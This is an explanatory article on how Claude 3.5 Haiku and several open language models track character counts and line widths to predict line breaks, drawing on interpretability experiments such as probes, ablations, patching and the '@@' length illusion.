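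f(d) = w₀ + w₁ cos(2πd/n) + w₂ cos(4πd/n) + w₃ cos(6πd/n) + …

Each wave takes two dimensions, except the fastest, which needs only one. For the w₁ wave, point i has the coordinates √w₁ cos(2πi/n) and √w₁ sin(2πi/n). Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), multiplying the matching coordinates of points i and j and adding the results gives w₁ cos(2π(i − j)/n), which is the w₁ wave. The constant w₀ takes one dimension. All of these fit in 150 dimensions, so the similarity is exactly f.

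With only five dimensions, there is room for the constant and two waves. The best approximation keeps the waves with the largest weights, which is also what PCA would pick out, and for a narrow hump these are the slowest ones. If the hump is very narrow, w₁ and w₂ are nearly equal and each is about twice w₀. After scaling the vectors back to length 1, the similarity becomes

s(d) = [1 + 2 cos(2πd/n) + 2 cos(4πd/n)] / 5

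This is 1 at d = 0, falls to 0 at 30 steps and to −0.25 at about 43, returns to 0 at 60, and reaches 0.2 at 75, on the far side of the circle. In the full sum, the faster waves would cancel these bumps. Without the faster waves, points that should be unrelated have negative or positive similarities, and the circle ripples when plotted in three dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also got ringing from a simulation with no waves built in. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling the rest, and let them move until they settled. The points formed a rippled loop with the same pattern of similarities. Narrowing the zone of attraction made the loop more curved. In three dimensions, the loop looked like the seam on a baseball, a shape that other researchers have found in models' representations of colours,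 dates and years.

Pure waves can only be an approximation, because a line of text has a beginning and an end and the model's features widen along it. The approximation is good in Haiku, where waves account for at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of PCA directions, which by construction capture the most variance possible. The derivation also implies that a narrower hump should come with stronger ringing. As predicted, the similarity between neighbouring counts became more sharply peaked from layer 0 to layer 3, and the secondary bumps grew.

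The argument so far explains why a rippled curve is useful to a model with limited space, but not how training produces one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose that such curves come from patterns in the text. How often two months or two years appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in time. Karkada's group proved that when this holds, simple word embeddings consist of waves, with the slowest ones strongest. Their result also explains why linear probes work on such curves. A probe can approximate a steadily rising number by adding waves together, and each extra wave it can use reduces its error.

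The proof covers word embeddings, and the predictions also matched the geometry of months and years in language models. But no word stands for "42 characters into the line", so a model has no co-occurrences of such words to learn from. A similar result may hold for the statistics of line breaks, but the theorem doesn't show this.

### Removing the count and replacing it

To test whether the model uses the character count, Gurnee and colleagues first ran an ablation, an experiment in which researchers delete part of a model's activations and see what changes. They set the leading PCA directions of the count to zero in one early layer and measured how much worse the model predicted each next token. Its predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

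Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that carry the count could also carry other information, and deleting them might have broken line wrapping by accident. Gurnee's group thought this less likely for directions that, like these, are active nearly all the time. Most predictions also survived the deletion, whereas other tokens would probably have suffered too if the directions carried much other information. Todd and colleagues had a comparable result in Llama-3.1-8B, where deleting three count directions sharply increased line-breaking errors and deleting three random ones had little or no effect.

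An ablation can't show that the directions represent a count, as opposed to something the model merely needs for line breaks. For this the researchers used patching, which replaces part of the activations with values from elsewhere. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count, 42, and added the average vector for some other count c:

patched activation = original activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

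They made the swap in three adjacent early layers, at "also" and "called", and kept the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" so the two would be consistent. If these vectors carry the count, a lower c should leave room for "aluminum" and make a line break less likely. The swap changed the model's line breaking even when they replaced only the part of the average vector in the six PCA directions.

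This is strong evidence that the six-dimensional curve carries information about position that the model relies on. However, it comes from a single prompt, and the model could be tracking tokens rather than characters. Lines with more characters usually have more tokens, so the average vector for 30 characters also tends to carry whatever the model represents about being six or seven tokens into a line, and swapping it in changes both the character and token information. The main reason to believe that the model is tracking characters is the length correction in the heads, which would serve no purpose if the model were only counting tokens. A sharper experiment would keep the number of tokens the same and vary only their lengths.

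### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus of mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a narrow track, one place cell after another becomes active, each over its own stretch of the track. The character-count features behave similarly as the model moves along a line. In both cases, units with overlapping ranges cover a continuous quantity. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the widening of the ranges to the way people and animals perceive numbers, which gets less precise as the numbers get larger.

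The widening in Haiku may result from accumulated error. The model estimates a total from many token lengths, so its errors would tend to grow with the number of tokens. If the count is less certain at 120 characters than at 20, finer features near 120 would be of little use. Nobody has tested this explanation. A similar one could apply to animals that judge distance by adding up their steps.

Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive but imperfect. The most important difference is that a place cell is a physical cell, which fires whether or not anyone is recording from it, while the ten features come from a dictionary trained to describe the residual stream with few active features at a time. Such a dictionary will tend to cover any smooth curve with overlapping patches, so the patches might be due to the dictionary as much as to Haiku. Dictionaries of different sizes produced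 nearly the same patches, which counts against this worry, but all of them were trained to use few active features. The evidence for the curve itself is stronger, because the curve also appears in plain averages of the residual stream, which need no dictionary.

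## How the model detects the end of a line, and what misleads it

To decide whether to break a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both the line's current length and the line width, which it has to estimate from the earlier lines. A line of 42 characters is nearly full in the aluminum prompt but less than a third full in a document with 150-character lines. The model then has to work out how much space is left and judge whether the next word fits.

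The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that these tokens have their own features for the number of characters since the previous break, and that these features cover overlapping ranges, as the character-count features do. The model seems to compute this number much as it computes the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. The counting heads use the last line break as a sink for spare attention, and this probably has to change when the current token is itself a line break.

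When the model reaches "called", the count is in the residual stream at that token and the width is in the stream at an earlier one. Only attention heads can bring the two together.

### Rotating one curve onto the other

A head's QK part determines where the head attends. It multiplies the stream at the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at each earlier token by another matrix to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's token.

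Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for the character count, and compared the two sets of directions. In the residual stream, each count best matched the equal width, but with a cosine of only about 0.25. They then passed the count directions through the query matrix of one particular attention head and the width directions through its key matrix. This raised the cosine of the best matches to nearly 1, and each count now best matched a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

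Gurnee and colleagues call heads like this one boundary heads. A boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, meaning the character count is a little below the line width. They found this head with an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the head mainly matched a feature for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with one for "the current count is 35–50".

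A toy case shows how one head can do this for every line width. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that counts and widths lie on the same circle of 150 steps. Count i is at the angle 2πi/150 and width k is at 2πk/150. The head rotates every count forward by e steps and then compares it with the width. The head's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(2π(k − i − e)/150)

The score depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and it is highest when exactly e remain. With e = 5, a count of 45 on a 50-character line scores 1, and so does a count of 95 on a 100-character line. The head needs no separate rule for each width. (A circle is too simple in one respect, since the start of a 150-character line would look like its end. Haiku's curve has two separate ends.)

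Haiku's curve winds through six dimensions. Most winding curves can't slide along themselves under a single linear operation, but curves built from waves can. Each wave has its own pair of dimensions, so a head can move every point the same number of steps along the curve by turning the slowest wave's pair by some angle, the next one's by twice that angle, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the rippled loops in their simulation of points on a sphere don't generally allow this. A shortage of dimensions may therefore explain why Haiku's curve ripples, but not why it can slide along itself. Training may have favoured a curve that can do this because the model has to compare counts, though nobody has shown this.

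The ringing in the count vectors carries over to these scores, so each count also weakly matches widths far from its own. This does little harm because a head exponentiates its scores before turning them into shares of attention, so the best match dominates.

### Why multiplying two plain numbers fails

If the model represented the character count and the line width as single numbers, each along a straight axis, the attention head's score would be their product. After 45 characters, the score would be 2,250 on a 50-character line and 4,500 on a 100-character line, even though the longer line has 55 characters left. Any threshold low enough to flag the nearly full line would therefore also flag the longer one. For a given width, the score would rise at the same rate all the way along the line, with no distinct change near the end.

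A head could shift both numbers before multiplying them, which helps somewhat. With a shift of b,

(b + i)(b − k) = b² + b(i − k) − ik

and if b is large, the middle term, which tracks the space left, outweighs the last one. But with b = 1,000, a 150-character line with 8 characters left scores the same as a 50-character line with about 28 left. The differences that matter also sit on top of a constant of 1,000,000. A larger b would make the comparison more accurate but the constant even bigger, which is awkward for a network with noisy activations. Rotation avoids this trade-off because the score depends on the difference from the start.

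### Several heads for one distance

A single boundary head's score doesn't determine how much space is left, because it falls off on both sides of the peak. In the toy case with e = 5, the head scores 0.992 with either 2 or 8 characters left, since both are three steps from the peak. Adding a second head with e = 12 separates the two cases, because it scores 0.914 with 2 characters left and 0.986 with 8.

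Haiku has the same problem and solves it in the same way. One of its boundary heads, head 0 in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. At least one head is therefore sensitive to small changes at any distance up to 20 characters. As with the counting heads in layer 0, each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, while the sum of the outputs follows a curve. Here the curve is evenly spaced and lies in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variance in how the model represents the characters remaining. The running count needs six dimensions, but it covers a much larger range.

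After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there were others, because one head alone could not produce a curved output. Several layers contain similar sets of about three boundary heads. In one set, a head matches each character count with a slightly smaller line width, so it responds most when the current line is already longer than the previous one. This may be useful because most lines stop short of the limit. In the aluminum prompt, for example, the previous line has 47 characters and the current one can run to 50.

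The researchers compare the features that respond to these heads to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. In both groups, different members respond most strongly at different distances. The parallel is in one way firmer than the one between count features and place cells, because the heads are fixed parts of the model and researchers can measure how each responds to distance without using a sparse dictionary. But unlike a wall, which an animal can see or touch, the margin isn't marked in the text.

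### Looking for the same mechanism elsewhere

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the same geometry. These heads track how close a piece of text is to its expected end. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to predict where a third would end. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then expected the third string to end at about the shorter length.

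This supports the account of Haiku by showing that a model can store a length at the mark that closes a stretch of text and use it later. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) is harder to interpret. It studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each head, Bassi and Tomar measured the distances between the average vectors for different values, before and after the head's query matrix acted on them. The head's "twist score" is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels roughly in order. For the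 size of numbers, they scored nearly as high (0.72) but scrambled the order.

Bassi and Tomar treat this as a test of whether the twisting in Haiku generalises, but their twist score measures distortion. A head that rotated a curve perfectly would score zero, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged. They also looked at one quantity at a time, while a boundary head's role is to compare two. Their study therefore provides little evidence on whether other models have boundary heads for brackets or indentation. Their interventions don't settle that question either, because they measured how well a probe could still read the quantity, not what the model wrote.

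### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads feed features that sit about a third of the way through Haiku and respond when the end of the line is near, whatever the next word is. Later features combine this information with the word the model is about to write. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature responds when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for being close to the boundary.

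Gurnee and colleagues call features of this kind break predictors. They also found break suppressors, which respond when the next word only just fits and make a line break less likely. Some break predictors respond to tokens that have no width, such as one that marks the next word as capitalised. The model has to keep this marker next to its word, so if a word such as "Aluminum" doesn't fit, the model has to break the line before the marker.

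The line should break when the number of characters remaining, i, is less than the number the next word needs, j, including the space before it. In the aluminum prompt, i is 8, while j is 9 for "aluminum" and 4 for "tin". On a graph of i against j, the diagonal i = j separates the cases that call for a break from those that don't.

To test whether Haiku arranges the two numbers like this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations about 90% of the way through the network for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately. Adding a vector for i to a vector for j therefore gives something close to a point on the graph, and a flat plane can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't, as the diagonal does on the graph. If both numbers had been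 added along a single direction, the model could not have distinguished a 9-character token with 8 characters remaining from an 8-character token with 9 remaining, though only the first calls for a break.

On real text, the plane had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not. Some of the errors come from reducing the model's activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The averages also used the token that actually came next, as if the model always predicted it correctly.

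A better procedure would consider every word that might come next. The ideal probability of a line break is the total probability of all the words that don't fit:

P(break) = Σ P(w), summed over words w that need more than the remaining characters

Haiku doesn't appear to rule out only the words that don't fit and leave the rest at their usual probabilities. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, the model's predictions were quite different from those for the wrapped version. Haiku may have a partial substitute, since some break predictors and suppressors also make all long tokens less likely. This could help when the model is wrong about the next word, because the actual word still has to fit.

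### Changing the estimate of the space left

To test whether Haiku uses its estimate of the characters remaining, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the two experiments they had run on the character count. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the estimate at the last token of the aluminum prompt with the average vector for a different number of characters remaining changed how likely the model was to break the line. Strictly, the model needs ten characters of space here, eight for "aluminum", one for the space before it and one for the full stop after it.

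The replacement test is a useful addition to the earlier test on the count, because changing the count could alter line breaking by some route unrelated to the width. In the replacement test, the researchers changed the estimate that is supposed to result from comparing the count with the width, and the model's decision about whether to break the line changed accordingly. Each test uses only one prompt.

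Todd and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B give a reason to interpret such interventions cautiously. On average, the model placed line breaks 13.5 characters from the right position. Todd and colleagues trained it to bring its count vectors closer to an ideal helix, without showing it where lines should break, and the error fell to 7.3 characters. But when they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying the helix from a model trained directly on line breaks, whose own error was 4.6, also gave an error of 12.9.

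So a cleaner count helped very little by itself, and most of the improvement came from other changes that the training made. This is compatible with the ablation results, because a model can depend on a measurement that isn't its main source of error. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the error may come from estimating the width or comparing the count with it. Copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement, which fits this explanation.

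### How the width is pooled, and other gaps

Gurnee and colleagues leave open how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. They suggest that the model could use the length of the longest line so far, or a moving average that gives more weight to recent lines.

In the aluminum prompt, the longest-line rule and the average give the same result. The earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters and the current line has 42, so the longest-line rule leaves 7 characters and an average leaves 5 or 6. Under both rules, "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't. "Carbon", which needs 7 characters with its space, would fit only under the longest-line rule. An average will generally be too low, because lines stop short of the limit and paragraphs often end with a short line. The longest-line rule can go wrong after a single overlong line, such as one with a web address that can't be broken,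 and it would never adapt if the document switched to narrower lines. A researcher could test which rule the model uses by making one early line much longer than the rest and checking where later lines break.

Some of Haiku's features respond to how many characters short of the limit the previous line ended. Gurnee and colleagues explain that this helps to predict the first word of the new line, which must have been too long to fit in the remaining space. In principle, the same information puts an upper bound on the line width, but it is unknown whether the model uses it for this.

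Words made of several tokens are another problem for the account above, because the first token is shorter than the word. The researchers also didn't study how the model allows for uncertainty in its own count, or how it treats text whose source characters differ from those a reader sees, such as a link written in the formatting language Markdown.

### Two at signs

If we understand a mechanism, we should be able to predict what will break it. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else the counting heads do in ordinary text, including git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, a pair of at signs, "@@", sets off a header that gives line numbers. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the "@@" instead. This makes sense in a diff, where the text that matters may start partway through the line.

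The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers describe this as a visual illusion for language models.

To test whether any stray symbols would have had this effect, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Half of the pairs were a single character repeated, but this made no clear difference. Most pairs moderately changed the line break's original probability of 0.79 but left it the most likely next token. Only a few disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these are common in code or used to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting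 heads also tended to have a larger effect on the line break.

This is decent evidence for the proposed mechanism, though the link between attention and line breaking is a correlation. It would also help to know how many of the harmless pairs were common in code. Nearly any pair of punctuation marks can look like code, so it is easy to see a pattern in a short list after the fact. The "@@" result avoids this problem because the researchers picked that pair for what the heads did in diffs, before they tried it in the aluminum prompt.

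They also asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and put "@@" inside one of them. The model tended to treat that piece as if it were only as long as the text after the "@@". In a made-up example, suppose one piece has 30 characters, 16 of them after the "@@", and the other has 20. The model would wrongly pick the 30-character piece as the shorter. If 24 characters came after the "@@", it would correctly pick the 20-character piece. The effect did not depend on the order of the options.

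The direct question is more informative than the line-breaking test. An inserted symbol could make a line break less likely just by making the passage look less like wrapped prose, without affecting the model's estimate of length. That doesn't explain why the answers to the direct question changed with the amount of text after the "@@". We would expect such answers if the model had started measuring in the wrong place.

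### Is it an illusion?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. One family of explanations holds that the visual system treats the arrowheads as depth cues, which are usually helpful among solid objects but misleading in a flat drawing. Gurnee and colleagues see a similar pattern in Haiku, where a cue that is reliable in diffs distorts an estimate of length elsewhere. They offer the misapplied cue as one possible interpretation and say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human vision.

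The same symbol misleads the model when it wraps text and when it answers a question about length, so the fault probably lies in a measurement that both tasks share. The word "illusion" conveys this better than "error" does. But people still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them, which is a large part of what makes that illusion striking. The experiments don't show that Haiku's mistake persists in a similar way. If explaining in the prompt that the "@@" was a typing error were enough to restore the right answer, the mistake would look more like a misunderstanding of the symbol's meaning.

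It is also debatable whether the model misread the text. "@@" almost never appears in ordinary prose, so it is some evidence that the passage is part of a diff, where it can be correct to measure from that point. A person who skipped the page number when counting the words on a page would be doing something similar. On this reading, the model measured a reasonable quantity, but not the one the researchers intended. A wrong answer to the direct question about length is harder to excuse this way, because that question asks about the pieces of text as they stand. The term "misapplied cue" covers both cases without assuming that Haiku sees lines as people do.

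## Line counting in other models, and where it comes from

Most of this account is based on experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect. Haiku also accepts images, so it may have learned about line lengths from pictures of pages. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, help with both problems, because anyone can repeat the experiments on them and some were trained only on text.

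In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026), of the technology company T-Tech, tested five families of open models. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. At each place where a line should end, they checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a line break. They also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count. The table gives the best fit for each model.

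| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe fit (R²) | Layer of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Google's Gemma-2 models did best, scoring between 71.1% and 78.1%. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did worst at every size. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models to study how models learn, and the number in each name gives the model's size in millions of parameters.

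The Pythia results show that a model can learn to wrap text without images. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that EleutherAI trained these models on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The Pile contains only text, yet Pythia-410m predicted almost two-thirds of the line breaks. Images may still have helped Haiku learn to wrap text.

Even a model that counted perfectly would score below 100% accuracy, because it still has to guess the next word, and nothing before the first line break reveals the width. But the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that predicted a line break after every token would score 100%. Sinii and Balagansky also report the average probability of a line break at the right places, which was 0.575 for Gemma-2-9B and between 0.053 and 0.099 for the GPT-2 models. About one token in 34 is a line break in text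 this wide, so a model that ignored its position would give 0.03 everywhere, slightly less than the GPT-2 models give at the right places.

### What the probes add

The probes fit much worse than Haiku's. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with about 5 for Haiku. A model could do that well by counting tokens. If token lengths average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, an estimate based only on the number of tokens would typically be off by about 10 characters halfway along the line, after 17 tokens, and by about 14 at the end.

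So the probes can't show that these models track characters. The line breaks are better evidence, because an estimate that was off by 14 characters would often put the break in the wrong place. But we would need to count false alarms to be sure.

Sinii and Balagansky describe their probes as correlational, and in their results probe fit did not always match how well a model predicts line breaks. The probe for Pythia-160m fitted slightly better than the one for Pythia-410m, though the smaller model predicted only about half as many line breaks. The probe for Gemma-3-4B fitted poorly, although models in its family wrap text well. To predict a line break, a model also needs the line width and a way to compare it with the count, and a probe for the count measures neither.

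The count was easy to read after Haiku's second layer, whereas the best layer for reading it in the open models was never one of the first two. Three dimensions capture 94–98% of the variance in the open models' average count vectors, except in GPT-2, while capturing 95% in Haiku takes six. A curve with fewer dimensions can include fewer of the fast waves that separate neighbouring counts, which would be consistent with a coarser count in the open models. However, Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee's group used 28, so the difference may come partly from the data.

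These models also clearly resemble Haiku. In published sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, Sinii and Balagansky found features that respond most at particular positions in a line, such as one in Llama that peaks at around 62 characters. Automatic labels for these features often missed this role. In the strongest models, the average vectors also form a helix. They estimate that it would complete a turn in about 155 characters, nearly the same as the line width. That match may mean little, because PCA tends to produce such curves from any smoothly changing series of vectors.

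### How much Llama depends on its helix

Todd and colleagues' interventions on Llama-3.1-8B gave seemingly conflicting evidence about whether the model uses its count. Deleting three count directions badly disrupted line breaking, but copying in a cleaner helix barely improved it.

These experiments used different directions, which explains much of the conflict. For the deletion, Todd and colleagues removed the three leading PCA directions of the average count vectors, which raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 characters to 22.5. For the helix, they used the directions of three probes, one fitted to predict the count and two to predict the cosine and sine of its angle around a circle. Deleting these three probe directions made little difference on lines of up to 150 characters, the range on which they had fitted the probes, but hurt performance more on wider lines.

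So copying the cleaned helix changed directions that the model hardly needs at familiar widths, and unsurprisingly it helped little. This result doesn't undermine the evidence that Llama uses the PCA directions. The two sets of directions can differ because a model may carry the same information in several places, and a probe only has to find one that predicts well.

It is harder to explain why training the model towards a helix worked at all, cutting the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Todd and colleagues also tried other targets:

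- Training the count probe to give the right number, with no curve involved, gave an error of 7.9.
- Spacing the counts evenly along a straight line gave 8.4.
- Putting the ideal helix in three random directions gave 10.6.
- Putting it in the PCA directions gave 13.2, almost no improvement.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from more accurate counting in the early layers. The helix adds a little, but only in certain directions. The improvement was spread widely through the model's activations. Todd and colleagues compared the original and retrained models at layer 5 and copied across the directions that differed most. Copying 64 of them recovered none of the improvement, and copying 1,024 of the 4,096 recovered only about two-thirds of it.

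Calling the curve a helix may also be an overstatement. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the chosen directions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300. A true helix would begin a second turn at around 155 characters, but Llama's curve does not in those three dimensions. These results don't undermine the original claim that a model keeps its count in a few directions and uses it to break lines, but they give much less support to the idea that the curve's exact shape matters. Gurnee's group had better evidence about shape in Haiku, where they could see how the attention heads used it.

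The average error of 13.5 characters is also a misleading measure of how well Llama counts. Its first predicted line break came too early about a third of the time. Most of the errors were small, but some breaks came 40 to 100 or more characters early. Errors were largest after only one to three lines, where they averaged 32.9 characters, and training the model directly on line breaks cut this to 6.8. The model needs earlier lines to estimate the width and to tell that the text is wrapped at all, but not to count the characters in the current line, so many of the large errors are probably not counting errors.

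### A countdown shared between tasks

Neither Todd's group nor Sinii and Balagansky looked for the heads that compare the count with the width. Dunefsky and colleagues found three heads that do a similar job in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using a task unrelated to line breaks. They asked the model for sentences of a set length ending in a set word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always got the length exactly right.

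To find where the model stores the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues took activations from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence and copied them into a prompt that asked for a longer one. Copying them at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, made the model much more likely to write "telescope" early. The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, then abruptly stopped working, so layer 18 must move the target length to later tokens. Only three attention heads in that layer moved much information from the "-word" token. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end.

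The same heads also handle unstated lengths, such as the shared length of several DNA sequences, which the model stores at the closing marks. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys that the heads read at these marks with the keys at "-word". The key for each sentence length best matched the key for a proportionally longer or shorter sequence, and the relation was close to linear across the pairs of tasks they compared (R² of 0.93 to 0.97). So the model stores lengths it measured and lengths it read as numbers in much the same form, apart from a conversion between units.

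To search for other uses, they then averaged the layer's attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, subtracted the average elsewhere, and used the result as a probe on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations. The probe responded strongly near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, of cells in text tables and of SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long. It also responded throughout a haiku, most strongly at the end of the second line.

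Dunefsky and colleagues picked these examples by hand from summaries written by another language model, so the list shows variety but not how often the probe is right. Their probe also read the whole layer's attention output, including heads other than the three. Tweets often end in a link or hashtag, so the probe could be responding to signs of an ending instead of a length. The controlled experiments with strings and sentences are much stronger evidence.

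If the sharing is real, a model that learned to count down in tables and hashes would already have part of what it needs to wrap prose, and might need fewer wrapped documents to learn the rest.

### Why prediction rewards counting

Training can produce a character count even if nobody asks for one. It lowers the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. This loss is measured in bits and is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token.

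In a document with 50-character lines, about one token in 12 is a line break. A model that predicts line breaks from this frequency alone gives each one a probability of 1/12, for a loss of 3.6 bits. It also gives a line break a probability of 1/12 at each of the other 11 tokens, which adds 1.4 bits in total, so the loss is 5.0 bits per line. Haiku gave the line break in the aluminum prompt a probability of 0.79, for a loss of 0.34 bits. If it rarely gives line breaks much probability elsewhere, counting reduces the loss by more than 4 bits per line.

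Even a crude count helps. Suppose a model can tell only whether it is in the first or second half of a line. It can rule out a line break for the first six tokens and assign it a probability of 1/6 at each of the other six, which lowers the loss to 3.9 bits per line. Counting tokens would lower it further, and so would adjusting for their lengths. Training makes small changes that lower the loss, so it can build the ability in stages, each useful before the counter is finished. Haiku's layer 0 heads, which combine a rough token count with a correction for length, look like the product of such a process, but nobody has published a record of how they developed during training.

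Michaud and colleagues offer a theory of which abilities a model learns. They propose that knowledge comes in separate skills, and that models learn these roughly in order of how often each one helps with prediction. If a skill helps on a fraction p of D training examples, and learning it takes τ relevant examples, the model learns it when

D · p ≥ τ

If a skill takes a million examples to learn and helps on one token in 10,000, for example, a network would need 10 billion tokens to learn it. Network size also matters, because a small network runs out of capacity before it learns the rarer skills. In a test with 500 artificial tasks, networks learned the common tasks first, and learned each task only once they had enough data or were large enough.

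In real text, however, Michaud and colleagues found that the predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. They also grouped a model's predictions by how training on each would change the weights. Gurnee and colleagues point out that line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. So line wrapping seems to be common enough in the Pile for even a tiny model to start learning it.

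### From statistics to a curve

The reward for counting doesn't explain why the count lies on a curve. The theory of Karkada and colleagues covers words, but one of their experiments suggests how to extend it to positions in a line. They took word statistics from Wikipedia, removed every record of two months appearing together, and computed embeddings from the rest. The months, excluding "May", which is also an ordinary verb, still formed a circle in the right order.

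Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" is more common near "December", and "beach" near "August". Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a hump centred on zero. Averaging over the year gives the probability that words i and j appear together:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

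Here K depends only on the time between the dates most associated with the two words, which is the condition that produces waves and circles. When many words follow this pattern, deleting the 144 entries that link months to months hardly changes the pattern, because the remaining words still determine each month's place in the year.

The character count is also a hidden quantity that affects the text without being named in it, but it affects much less of the text, mainly the line breaks and the lengths of the words around them. More fundamentally, the model has to compute a character count from the context, whereas "December" has its own embedding, which can have a fixed place on a circle. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover how context changes a representation.

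A natural extension would compare what follows two positions. On a 50-character line, a break within the next few words is about as likely after 40 characters as after 41, but much less likely after 10. A model that represents positions by what is likely to follow would place 40 and 41 close together and 10 further away. Applying this to every pair of counts might produce a curve, but that would need a separate proof.

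### Training data or size?

Sinii and Balagansky conclude that the ability depends more on training data than on size. Their main evidence is that GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of line breaks, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many, predicted 63.8%. This does show that size isn't enough, as do the scores within the GPT-2 family, which all lie within 8 percentage points of each other even though the largest model has about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest.

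The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the Pile includes code, emails and court opinions, which often have fixed line widths. But the two families also differ in the amount of training text, their tokenizers and how they represent token order, any of which could affect counting. Sinii and Balagansky also tested only 150-character lines, which are much wider than the lines in most old emails, so GPT-2 might do better at 70 or 80 characters.

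Another result suggests that the amount of text isn't the main explanation. Qwen3-0.6B is bigger than Pythia-410m, and Alibaba trained it on far more text, yet it predicted only 39.0% of line breaks. This may be because wrapped text was a smaller share of its training data, but that is a guess. Size does matter within some families. The larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, scored between 60.7% and 67.8%, and Pythia's score rose by 28 points between 160 and 410 million parameters. Size seems to help when counting helps predict the training data.

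A controlled experiment would train models that differ only in the line breaks of their training text. One version of the corpus would keep its wrapped documents, and another would unwrap them. A third would move the same number of line breaks to random gaps between words, to check whether models benefit just from seeing the line-break token more often. Each version would be used to train models of several sizes, with the same tokenizer and number of tokens, and each training run would be repeated several times to allow for chance. The tests should cover many line widths and count false alarms as well as correct breaks.

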